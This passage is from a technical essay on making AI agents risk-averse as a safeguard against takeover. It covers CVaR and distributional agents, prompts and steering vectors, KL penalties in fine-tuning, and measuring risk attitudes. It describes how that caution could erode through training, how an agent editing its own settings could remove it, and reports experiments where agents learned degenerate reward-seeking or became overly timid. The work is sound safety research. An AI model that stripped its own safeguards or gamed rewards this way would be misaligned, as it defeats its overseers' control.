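An agent that maximizes the average signs the contract, or takes the coin flip if the contract is unavailable. The CVaR agent takes the $40 because it considers only the worst quarter of outcomes, which is the lowest of the four quantiles. If the developer changes τ to 0.75, it averages the lowest three quantiles, scores the contract at $43.3, and signs it. The CARA agent also signs the contract but prefers the $40 to the flip. All of these agents can use the same network.

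The returns here are dollars, but most distributional value functions predict reward, so a cautious decision rule makes the agent cautious about reward. To make the agent risk-averse about money, as Thornley and MacAskill want, a developer would have to train the value function to predict the agent's own resources.

### Why further training need not erode the caution

In the one-logit policy, training pushed the logit toward gambling because the flip paid $10 more on average. A distributional agent has no such logit. Further training on the coin flip brings its quantiles closer to $0, $0, $100 and $100, and the CVaR of an accurate estimate is still $0. The developer can let the agent act risk-neutrally during training and apply the cautious rule only afterwards.

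However, this works only if later training keeps fitting the whole distribution. If it corrected only the average of the quantiles, the flip's four estimates could all drift to $50 without increasing the training error, and the CVaR agent would then take the flip. The argument also doesn't cover networks that output action probabilities directly, as in policy-gradient methods.

The original IQN experiments didn't test whether caution survives further training. Dabney and colleagues reported that IQN reached a median score of 218% of human performance on 57 Atari games, compared with 79% for an earlier algorithm that learned only averages. That version of IQN chose actions by their average return. They also tried risk-sensitive rules on six games, but still measured the average score. Two risk-averse rules did much better than the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault, perhaps because caution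 kept the agent alive longer. The more cautious of the two lost some performance on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking rule did significantly worse than the risk-neutral one on three of the six games. In these tests the rule also affected the training targets, so it shaped the learned distribution as well as the final choice of action.

Recent work measures bad outcomes directly. In *Value Flows* (2025), an agent repeatedly chooses whether to replace something. The policy with the best average return never replaces it, while the policy with the best CVaR at τ = 0.1 replaces it in one late state to avoid a highly variable reward. Ordinary Q-learning, which stores only averages, immediately found the first policy but could not learn the second. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) does more of its computation at decision time, using a planner that searches possible futures to find the best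 CVaR. It reports how far the planner falls short of the best CVaR as the number of simulations changes.

### Predictions about a different policy

A learned distribution describes what happens if the agent keeps acting as it did in training. If the agent will use the cautious rule for later choices, the predictions can be wrong even when the network has learned the distribution perfectly.

Suppose an agent can take $35 now, or wait and then choose between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing. During risk-neutral training it always waited and flipped the coin, so the network predicts that waiting leads to $0 or $100 with equal probability. With τ = 0.25, waiting has a CVaR of $0, so the agent takes the $35. If it had waited, the same rule would have rejected the coin flip and taken the $40, so the agent ends up with $5 less than it could have had without gambling.

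The developer can prevent this by also using the cautious rule in training, as Dabney and colleagues did. But then the distribution is accurate only for that rule, so changing τ later would bring back the mismatch.

### Cautious steps and cautious plans

Even if the predictions match the agent's own behavior, choosing the action with the highest CVaR at every step can fail to optimize either static or dynamic CVaR, both standard measures. Lim and Malik (2022) prove this in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*. Static CVaR is the CVaR of the total return, as seen from the start. Dynamic CVaR works backward, taking at each step the CVaR of the next reward plus the dynamic CVaR of whatever follows.

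Their examples can be put in dollars with a game that offers a 60% chance of winning $100 and, after a loss, one more 60% chance. A player who always tries again after a loss wins nothing 16% of the time and $100 otherwise. At τ = 0.25, the worst quarter of outcomes consists of that 16% and another 9% in which the player wins, so the CVaR of the total winnings is $36.

Suppose the agent can take $1 instead of playing, and has no decisions to make once the game begins. Under the step-by-step rule, the agent compares $36 with $1 and plays. Dynamic CVaR values the second chance at $0 because it fails 40% of the time, and then values the whole game at $0 for the same reason, so by that measure the agent should take the $1.

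Now suppose the $1 is available only after a loss in the first round. The rule assigns the second chance a value of $0, so the agent takes the dollar. It then ends with $1 in 40% of games and $100 in the rest, for a static CVaR of $1. Using the second chance would have raised the static CVaR to $36. The rule is therefore too cautious by static CVaR, although it is too bold by the other measure.

Lim and Malik correct the rule for static CVaR by using Bäuerle and Ott's running threshold, which the agent needs because CVaR is time-inconsistent. In this game the threshold is $100. After a first loss, the second chance falls short of the threshold by $40 on average and the sure dollar falls short by $99, so the agent takes the second chance. One learned distribution per action is enough if the best policy does not depend on past rewards, but otherwise the agent may need a different distribution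 for every threshold.

In deciding when to exercise stock options, the repaired method did better than the step-by-step rule across the CVaR levels tested, especially the more cautious ones. Training used simulated prices, and one of the tests used real prices from 2016 to 2019. On Asterix, with τ = 0.25, the step-by-step rule scored lower than a risk-neutral agent, both on average and in the worst quarter of games. The Asterix result comes from 30 million training steps with three random seeds, and longer training might change it.

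Lim and Malik did not prove that their training method always converges. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticizes that gap and offers an alternative that is guaranteed to converge and also works for other risk measures. The problem is not fully solved. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), a newer distributional method for total-return measures inherits the sparse rewards of Bäuerle and Ott's approach, in which the learner gets feedback only at the end of an episode.

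### Losses too rare to learn

A cautious rule depends most on the part of the distribution with the least data. Lim and Malik used 100 quantiles in most of their experiments, and the lowest of these is at the 0.5% level. If an action usually earns $60 but loses $10,000 in 0.4% of cases, all 100 quantiles are $60. The predicted average and CVaR are then both $60, so the agent prefers this action to a sure $40. Its true average is about $20, and its true CVaR at τ = 0.25 is a loss of about $101. An agent with an ordinary value function and enough data would have learned the true average and taken the $40.

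More quantiles would help, and IQN can estimate any quantile level, but the network still needs examples of this loss, and there is about a one in five chance that it never occurs in 400 tries.

Dabney and colleagues also distinguish randomness in the environment from uncertainty due to limited data. Their network learns only the first, so it can predict a narrow range of returns for a situation it has never encountered. This is a serious limitation for a safeguard against takeover, since a model would have no experience of successful or failed takeovers.

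### A setting that anyone with access can change

A developer can read τ directly and adjust it without retraining. But anyone who can edit the agent's code can set τ to 1, which immediately makes the agent risk-neutral. That could be a customer who wants higher average returns, a thief who has copied the system, or the agent itself if it can modify its own software. Risk aversion in the weights is harder to remove, though a short period of fine-tuning might be enough.

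### Prompts and steering in language models

Language models usually generate text without estimating a distribution of returns. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, classify methods of influencing a model by whether they alter its weights, its prompt, its internal activations, or the decoding procedure that turns its predictions into text. Prompts, activation steering and reranking of finished answers do not change the weights. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* is a mixed case, because the user sets τ at run time but the model learns how to respond to it through fine-tuning.

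A prompt is the simplest way to apply risk aversion at decision time. Dhoot and colleagues put a written description of a risk-averse character, including the CARA formula, into the system prompt of two Qwen and two Gemma models. All four became risk-averse to a similar degree, whereas training the same character into the weights worked much better on Gemma than on Qwen. When the researchers changed the question format, however, the best trained version of each Qwen model did better than the prompted one. A prompt also has no effect if someone leaves it out.

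Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs. To find one for risk, Zhu and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct make 3,000 choices between gambles over $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, the chosen gamble stayed and a random new one replaced the other, so gambles the model tended to choose appeared more often. The researchers then used the pattern of activations that best predicted these preferences as the vector. Adding the vector made the model more willing to choose gambles such as an 80% chance of $4,000 over a sure $3,000, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A vector built from words associated with risk and safety had little effect.

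The strength of the vector is a less exact setting than τ or α, because it doesn't correspond to any particular utility function. The best layer to add it at also varied, from layer 39 for choices between gambles to layer 8 for ratings of real-world risks. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that steering is often unreliable and can be counterproductive. Zhang and colleagues found steering less effective than fine-tuning at very high stakes.

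Both methods also depend on the network that further training changes. A model may learn to follow a prompt about caution less closely if that earns more reward, and a vector that works with one version of the weights may not work with the next. So the argument that training cannot affect the rule is weaker for these methods than for CVaR applied to a table of quantiles.

### Reranking several answers

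Reranking is closer to the distributional agent. The model writes several answers, another system estimates a distribution of scores for each, and a fixed rule selects one. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same exponential formula as a CARA agent to ratings from different people. Suppose one answer gets 8 from all four raters and another gets 10, 10, 10 and 4. The second has the higher average, 8.5, but with a risk parameter of 1 its certainty equivalent is about 5.4, compared with 8 for the first, so the rule selects the first.

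One version of the method takes the answers whose certainty equivalents are close to the best and picks the one raters disagree about least. Compared with picking the answer with the highest average, this raised the mean rating from a separate group of raters from 7.56 to 8.08 on a set of chat questions, and from 6.73 to 7.62 on the worst 10% of questions. The overall mean may have risen because some answers get the top average from a few raters by luck, and answers that raters agree about are less prone to this. Zou and colleagues also applied the rule to two models that had been through different kinds of preference training. Scores on the worst questions rose from 7.11 to 7.41 and from 7.20 to 7.60, which suggests that the rule doesn't depend heavily on how the model was trained.

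A reranker can also account for uncertainty in its scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers unlike those the reward model normally handles, to reduce the chance that a scoring error makes the reranker choose an unusual answer. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) applies CVaR during image generation. In one test the worst results improved but the average fell, while in others both improved.

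None of these rerankers deals with the model's own money. To make a model risk-averse in resources, a developer would need a system that forecasts how much the model would gain or lose from each proposed action, and could then use the CARA formula to rank the actions.

Further training can still weaken a reranker by changing the answers it has to choose from. Suppose a model proposes either the sure $40 or the coin flip, and the reranker chooses from eight proposals. If the model proposes the flip half the time, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one proposal is the $40. If expected-return training raises the flip's share to 95%, that chance falls to 34%, and at 99.9% it is under 1%. The developer can avoid this by adding a safe option, such as declining to gamble, to every set of proposals.

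## How far a KL penalty protects a risk-averse starting policy

Later training can change the risk aversion stored in a model's weights, but developers can limit how far that training moves the model, usually with a KL penalty. This penalizes divergence from a reference policy, normally the model as it was when fine-tuning began. If the reference is risk-averse, the penalty preserves some of its caution. How much depends on the size of the penalty relative to the rewards, and many recent methods for training reasoning models use a very small penalty or none.

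### The penalized optimum

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one set of choice probabilities is from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)).

It is zero when the two policies match, and its unit is the nat. Penalized training maximizes

E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β now stands for the strength of the penalty. For one choice among actions with average rewards r(a), the best probabilities satisfy

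r(a) − β(ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + 1) + λ = 0,

where λ is the same for every action and makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) goes through this derivation, which ends with

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

In words, training multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by exp(average reward / β), and then Z rescales them.

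Suppose the reference policy takes the sure $40 over the coin flip for $100 in 95% of cases, and the reward is the number of dollars won. Its odds of gambling are 1 to 19. The flip pays $10 more on average, so training multiplies those odds by exp(10/β).

| β | Odds of gambling multiplied by | Still declines | Declines after three rounds, resetting the reference each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 94% | 91% |
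| 10 | 2.7 | 87% | 49% |
| 5 | 7.4 | 72% | 4% |
| 2 | 148 | 11% | under 0.001% |

The policy switches from mostly declining to mostly gambling at β = 10/ln 19, or about 3.4.

The riskiness of the flip does not affect these numbers. The trained policy would choose a sure $50 over the $40 exactly as often as it chooses the flip. The penalty preserves part of whatever the reference policy does, so it would protect a reckless reference policy just as well.

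A KL penalty also gives the least protection where the stakes are highest. For example, a policy choosing between a sure $70 and a coin flip for $100,000 gives up $49,930 on average by taking the sure money. If the reference policy gambles only once in a million times, β would have to be above roughly 3,600 for the trained policy to still take the $70 more often than not. A penalty that large would prevent the model from learning much from ordinary rewards.

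### Resetting the reference

The last column of the table assumes that each round of training uses the previous round's policy as its reference. Each round then multiplies the odds by the same factor again, so three rounds at β = 10 have the same effect as one round at β = 3.3. After ten rounds, the policy would decline less than 0.1% of the time.

This can easily happen when a developer trains a model in stages and measures each stage's penalty from the latest version. Some algorithms also update the reference by design. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that iterative variants of GRPO can use the current policy as the reference, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the model's recent weights. If the reference keeps following the policy, the penalty slows the drift toward gambling but does not stop it.

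In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference as a prior belief about which outputs are good, and exp(r/β) as evidence from the reward. The optimal policy is then the posterior, the belief after taking the evidence into account. At β = 10, for example, the evidence favors gambling by a factor of 2.7. Resetting the reference turns the posterior into a new prior and counts the same evidence a second time, which explains the compounding.

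Korbak and colleagues wanted to explain why the KL penalty works so well in language models. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, and the model loses its variety and often its fluency. The penalty makes the target a full distribution that keeps some of the original model's diversity. They acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) extends the interpretation to verifiable rewards and adds that practical algorithms only approximate the penalized objective.

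In the Alignment Forum discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one commenter called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and preferred to specify what one cares about and optimize that. This would mean building risk aversion into the reward, for example by making the reward concave in money.

### The link with exponential utility

A KL penalty doesn't supply any risk aversion, even though it is mathematically related to CARA preferences. The relation that produces caution involves an adversary, and expected-return training with a KL penalty has none.

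Imagine an adversary who can bias the coin before the agent flips it, but who pays β dollars for every nat by which the new odds differ from the fair ones. For a payoff X with true probabilities P, the adversary picks the probabilities Q that leave the agent worst off:

min over Q of { E_Q[X] + β KL(Q ‖ P) } = −β ln E_P[exp(−X/β)].

The right-hand side is the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent with α = 1/β. With β = 100, the adversary lowers the chance of heads to 26.9%, which reduces the flip's average payoff to $26.9. The adversary's payment adds $11.1, so the total is $38.0, the same as for the CARA agent with α = 0.01.

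Now replace the adversary with a friend who wants the agent to win:

max over Q of { E_Q[X] − β KL(Q ‖ P) } = β ln E_P[exp(X/β)].

The friend raises the chance of heads to 73.1%, and the flip is worth $73.1 − $11.1 = $62.0. This is as far above the $50 average as the CARA value is below it.

KL-penalized fine-tuning has the second form, except that the policy adjusts its own choices and can't bias the coin. The proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) implies that the highest value of the penalized objective is β ln Z. With the 95% reference and β = 10, that is $40.82, slightly more than the reference's average of $40.50. So the penalty slows the erosion of risk aversion but doesn't make the policy more risk-averse.

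Applying the Bayesian interpretation carelessly can make things worse. Suppose a developer collects finished episodes from the reference policy and reweights each one by exp(return/β). Because these returns include luck, won flips get an enormous weight. At β = 10, gambles make up 91% of the reweighted episodes, compared with 13% in the correct optimum.

### Rare behavior on a small budget

Making a policy always do something that the reference does with probability q requires a KL divergence of ln(1/q) nats from the reference. The reference takes the coin flip 5% of the time, so always taking it requires ln 20, or about 3 nats. A divergence of 10 nats is enough for training to make a policy always do something that the reference does once in 22,026 episodes.

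In a long episode, the KL divergence depends on how the behavior changes. If an episode contains 200 copies of the choice, switching each one separately from "decline" to "gamble" adds about 599 nats. But suppose the reference has a 0.1% chance of starting its reasoning by resolving to maximize average winnings, after which it would gamble every time. Making the policy always start this way adds only 6.9 nats. At β = 10 the penalty is $69, and the policy gains about $1,900 on average.

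Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Their reference policy is an ideal predictor of what trusted people would do. In a situation unlike anything in its data, this predictor gives some probability to the people suddenly adopting a simple rule, such as "maximize reward". Each extra bit needed to describe the switch halves its probability, so a switch with a short description remains fairly likely. Reinforcement learning can then make the switch happen with only a modest KL divergence from the reference, even if the trusted people would never behave that way. More data from those people helps only because the remaining unprecedented events take longer to describe, and the length of the description grows extremely slowly.

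No computer can run the ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real model. They had Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, write the student's lines in a conversation, and trained an agent to write the teacher's. They rewarded the agent according to how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They had first tried an ordinary per-token penalty, but once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty.

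The 20-nat agents, acting as teachers, learned to send empty messages because the student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half a point each. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost none. The 10-nat agents did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agents' in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agents' in 85%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would feature such a teacher. Lengthening the conversation without raising the KL limit didn't make silence less frequent, so they recommend monitoring total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

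The experiment shows that training can produce a switch to a simple, bad behavior with little KL penalty. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing strategies are generally simple, which the theory also requires. Risk aversion also differs from the case studied, because the reference policy would be a model trained to be cautious rather than a predictor of people. However, if that model learned caution from examples with small stakes, it may similarly give some probability to bold action when offered a chance at takeover, and even a small probability would be enough for training to make it bold with little KL penalty.

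There seems to be no detailed published reply to the paper. A LessWrong post, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, reaches a similar view informally. Its author expects the penalty mostly to keep individual sentences natural and to do little to restrain the model's long-term plans or preferences. Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the trusted people, and it asks for help when those models disagree. With high probability, it never makes an action more likely than the trusted people would, but nobody has a practical way to build it.

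### Choices that share parameters

The penalty adds one term to the gradient for the one-logit policy. If θ₀ is the reference's logit, then

dθ/dt = p(1 − p) × [10 − β(θ − θ₀)].

Training stops moving the policy at θ = θ₀ + 10/β, the optimum derived above. But the factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the push toward gambling and the pull toward the reference. If something else has driven p close to 0 or 1, the penalty can barely bring the policy back.

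In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5 models that could answer a question or abstain. A wrong answer lost points, and the training set included enough hard questions that answering everything would have lost points overall. Within ten training steps, the smaller model had almost stopped answering easy questions too. Its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although it got at least 94% of them right when forced to answer. By the end of training, the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty were both near zero. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. The larger model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

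In this case the model became too timid. The same mechanism could instead remove caution if training on many profitable gambles also changed choices the developer wanted to keep cautious. Che and colleagues note that penalizing the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), would prevent a complete collapse. As a policy approaches always gambling, the ordinary penalty never exceeds 3 nats, whereas the reversed penalty grows without limit.

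The penalty also applies only to the training prompts. If those are mathematics problems, it keeps the model's mathematical writing close to the reference's, but affects its choices about money only through shared parameters. A developer could add some money choices to the training set and apply the penalty to them without any reward, so that the only direct pressure on those choices would be toward the cautious reference.

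### KL penalties in current training

Most implementations of training on human preferences still used a KL penalty as of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book). In training on verifiable rewards, however, recipes for reasoning models often dropped the penalty to speed up learning, Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. He adds that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

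Some developers also report weakening or removing the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), on a large Chinese model, reports removing it "to accelerate RL improvement". *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and finds that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, sets the penalty's weight, β, to zero. Lambert, who worked on it, reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

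Where a penalty remains, it is usually small. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β. *AGPO* (2026) compared β values of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on mathematics problems and got the best single-attempt accuracy at 0, though only by about one percentage point. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, starts β at 0.005 and lowers it to 0.001 after 40 steps and to 0 after 80. It uses the early penalty to keep the model exploring.

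These rewards are mostly on a scale of about 0 to 1, so for a fair comparison, the running example's dollar amounts should be divided by 100, which makes the flip's advantage 0.1. At β = 0.05, the top of the typical range, the optimal policy still declines 72% of the time. At β = 0.01, it declines less than 0.1% of the time. A short run may stop well before it reaches this optimum, especially if the reference almost never gambles, but in that case the caution survives more because training was limited than because of the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly says that explicit penalties in RLHF often make little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence.

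Lambert says developers of agents now worry more about the policy drifting from the version that generated the current batch of episodes. Their methods ignore or limit updates where the two versions differ too much. This stabilizes training, but it resembles a KL penalty whose reference policy resets with every batch, so risk aversion can still erode over many batches.

### Staying close without a penalty

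Reinforcement learning may keep a model near its starting point even when β is zero. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They used either supervised training on example answers or GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards and no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models' scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed and were much higher than those of the supervised models.

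The researchers attribute the difference to how far each model moved from the original. The KL divergence from the original model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, and 71% for the language models. The training algorithm seemed to matter less. Models given supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning normally stays closer to the original because it trains on the model's own outputs, which already had fairly high probability.

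Other results are mixed. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing the penalty from GRPO raised a small model's average accuracy only from 53.4% to 54.0%, and inferred that the model stayed near its base, although similar accuracy is weak evidence of that. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles images and text learned faster without the penalty, then got worse as it moved away from the reference. With the penalty, it consistently did better on general benchmarks. None of these studies measured risk attitudes.

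Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards and under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting one. If a model passes its tests whether it takes the $40 or the coin flip, its starting policy is already optimal, so it keeps declining the flip 95% of the time. But when the reward is the number of dollars won, the only optimal policy is to always gamble, so there is no cautious optimal policy for training to converge to.

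## How a policy's risk attitude is inferred from its behavior

To show that training eroded a policy's risk aversion, a developer has to measure it before and after training. She can't read α directly from a neural network's weights, so she has to infer it from the policy's choices. Economists have long done this with people, and their methods also work for language models, with most of the same problems.

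### Choice lists and certainty equivalents

The best-known method is a list of paired lotteries that the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. In the version used in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023), the safe lottery pays $21 or $16 and the risky one pays $38.50 or $1. The chance of winning the higher prize is the same for both lotteries and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. Most people start with the safe lottery and later switch to the risky one. A risk-neutral person takes the safe lottery in the first four rows. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 takes it in the first five, but so does any with α between about 0.0073 and 0.026, so one list gives only a rough estimate of α.

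*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reports that Holt and Laury classed 56–81% of their participants as risk-averse, depending on the condition. Goeree and García-Pola think such lists of choices between safer and riskier lotteries exaggerate risk aversion. Any number of safe choices is compatible with a utility curve that is neither concave nor convex, and researchers rule out such curves only by assuming a particular family of curves. Their own test offers a choice between a lottery and a more spread-out version with the same average, such as a sure $50 and a coin flip for $100. A risk-averse person always prefers the less spread-out version. Of their 72 participants, 69.4% made five or more safe choices on the list, but only 29.6% of the answers in the new test fitted a concave curve. The two measures were uncorrelated.

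Certainty-equivalent elicitation keeps the gamble fixed and varies the sure amount. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which language models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, with each choice repeated 50 times. On this scale a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 rather than 10, the gamble's expected value, presumably because it takes the sure 10 when the options tie and the estimate falls halfway between 9 and 10. A developer looking for a small change after training would need to allow for such quirks.

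### Fitting α to noisy choices

Suppose a policy faces the coin flip for $100 against five different sure amounts, 20 times each.

| Sure amount | $30 | $35 | $40 | $45 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times it took the flip | 17 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Fitted number | 17.0 | 13.2 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The policy has no sharp switching point, so the model of its behavior needs a noise parameter. A simple choice is

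P(flip) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(C − s))),

where s is the sure amount, C is the flip's certainty equivalent, and κ is the policy's decisiveness. At κ = 0 it chooses at random, and at a very large κ it always takes the better option. The values that make these 100 choices most probable are C ≈ $38.0 and κ ≈ 0.22. The certainty equivalent implies α ≈ 0.010, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.008 to 0.012. Many researchers, including Ge and colleagues, put the difference in expected utility into the formula in place of C − s.

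Without the noise parameter κ, a developer could easily mistake noisier choices for eroded risk aversion. Suppose a policy chooses the flip over a sure $40 in 5% of cases before further training and 40% afterwards. Its choices might have become noisier, with κ down from 1.47 to 0.20 and the certainty equivalent still $38. Or it might have become less risk-averse, with κ unchanged and the certainty equivalent up to about $39.70. Offering a sure $30 instead would distinguish these explanations, because the noisier policy would take the flip only 83% of the time, while the less risk-averse one would almost always take it.

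A fitted utility curve also has to predict the policy's choices. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* fitted many families of utility function, including CARA, and tested them on held-out choices. The best one predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% of those of a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Guessing would get about half right, so the second model's fitted parameters are weak evidence of its preferences.

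### Loss aversion and decisiveness

Prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose between gambles, adds parameters for distorted probabilities and for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. In the usual version, a loss of x dollars is valued at −λx^σ, where λ measures loss aversion and σ sets the curvature. Ge and colleagues point out that λ and the noise parameter can't be estimated separately when every outcome is a loss.

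Suppose a policy must choose between a sure loss of $40 and a coin flip that loses $100 or nothing, with σ = 1 and no distortion of probabilities. The flip is worse by 10λ, so the log-odds of choosing it are −10κλ. A policy with λ = 2 and κ = 0.1 takes the flip 12% of the time, and so does one with λ = 1 and κ = 0.2. This choice therefore can't distinguish the two policies, but gambles that mix gains and losses can. For example, a policy with λ = 2 is indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin flip that wins $100 or loses $50, whatever its decisiveness κ.

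The study by Ge and colleagues used no mixed gambles, and the confound also distorted other parameters. The standard fit gave their human participants σ = 0.04, which implies extreme risk aversion. An alternative with separate noise parameters for gains and losses fitted about equally well but gave σ = 0.87, close to the values for most of the language models. A claim that training changed σ or λ should therefore hold under both fits.

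### Risk aversion or concave reward

Even perfectly consistent choices are not enough to tell whether an agent is risk-averse over its reward or maximizes the average of a reward that is concave in money. Suppose one agent's reward is the number of dollars it wins, and it has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over that reward with α = 0.01. A second agent maximizes the average of a different reward, 1 − exp(−0.01 × dollars). The two agents rank every one-time gamble over money the same way.

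The difference between the two agents often doesn't matter for the safety proposal, since both are risk-averse in money and would accept a modest payment, but it does matter for predicting what they will do when the reward changes. A developer who knows the reward independently of the agents' behavior can tell them apart. If the developer knows that an agent values each dollar equally, its caution must come from its attitude to risk. But the reward used in training may differ from what the network learned to pursue.

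Choices without risk can also help. If the second agent receives a separate reward for each payment, it prefers two payments of $40 (a total reward of 0.659) to one payment of $100 (0.632), while the first agent takes the $100. If the second agent's reward instead depends on its total wealth, this choice doesn't distinguish the agents, because both prefer the $100.

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) studies the easier problem in which the reward is known and only the utility function is unknown. It proves that behavior in a single environment can fit two utility functions that recommend entirely different policies in another. For instance, an agent that takes $40 over the coin flip could have α = 0.01 or α = 0.02. If offered $35 instead, it would flip the coin with α = 0.01 but take the money with α = 0.02. Observing the agent's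 optimal policies under all possible rewards and probabilities would identify its utility function uniquely. In practice, a developer can narrow the range of possible utility functions by varying the choices offered to the agent.

Three agents that value the original flip at $38 show which variations are useful:

| Agent | Flip for $100 | Same flip, $1,000 richer | 75% chance of $100 | Flip for $1,000 |
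|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $38 | $38 | $64 | $69 |
| Logarithmic utility, $60 of wealth | $38 | $49 | $65 | $192 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.806 | $38 | $38 | $69 | $380 |

Giving the agents extra wealth identifies the logarithmic agent, and changing the probability helps to identify the CVaR agent. Raising the stakes distinguishes all three. People's choices can also depend on wealth. When Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step game, 10 gave answers that depended on how much they had already won.

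### Inferring risk attitudes from longer behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its actions, and most versions assume that the agent is risk-neutral. Majumdar and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2017, and *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended their work. In their model, the agent judges each action by its worst average result over a set of probability distributions. For the CVaR agent in the table, the set contains every coin with between a 38% and a 62% chance of heads. Observed choices narrow down what this set could be. For example, if an agent takes the flip over a sure $35, its set can't include a coin with less than a 35% chance of heads.

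Singh and colleagues tested the method on ten people who drove a simulated car behind an erratic one. The method reproduced driving styles from very cautious to risk-neutral using a minute of each person's driving, and predicted their behavior better than a risk-neutral model did. But it assumes that risk attitudes scale with the stakes, as CVaR does. If it were fitted to a CARA agent's choices about $100, it would badly mispredict the agent's choices about $1,000.

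In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) adjust the parameters of a prospect-theory curve by gradient descent until the simulated agent acts like the observed one. In their examples, a grid world and a model of ride-sharing passengers, they fixed the agent's decisiveness in advance, so they did not have to separate it from risk attitude. Their error bound for each situation shrinks with the square root of the number of observations there, so halving the bound takes four times as much data.

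*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an ordinary reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, generally cannot replace a utility function in describing a risk-averse agent. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, if two such rewards rank all possible histories alike, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. No ordinary reward can therefore produce a return that equals the exponential utility of the original return across all histories. Exceptions include tasks shaped like a tree, where the current situation reveals everything that came before. A concave reward works for a single choice between $40 and a coin flip because that task has this shape.

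The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. If an observer sees only one policy, and it always takes the same action in the same situation, some ordinary reward makes that policy optimal. The policy can therefore always be explained as risk-neutral, however cautious it looks.

### Mistakes, option order and role-playing

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) show in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* how a failure of reasoning can look like a taste for risk. They told language models the points for right and wrong answers and let them refuse for 0 points. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused in 93–99% of cases when the task was a pure gamble, but in only 6–42% when it was a graduate-level science question. They evidently knew how to handle the gamble but often didn't apply that knowledge when answering a question.

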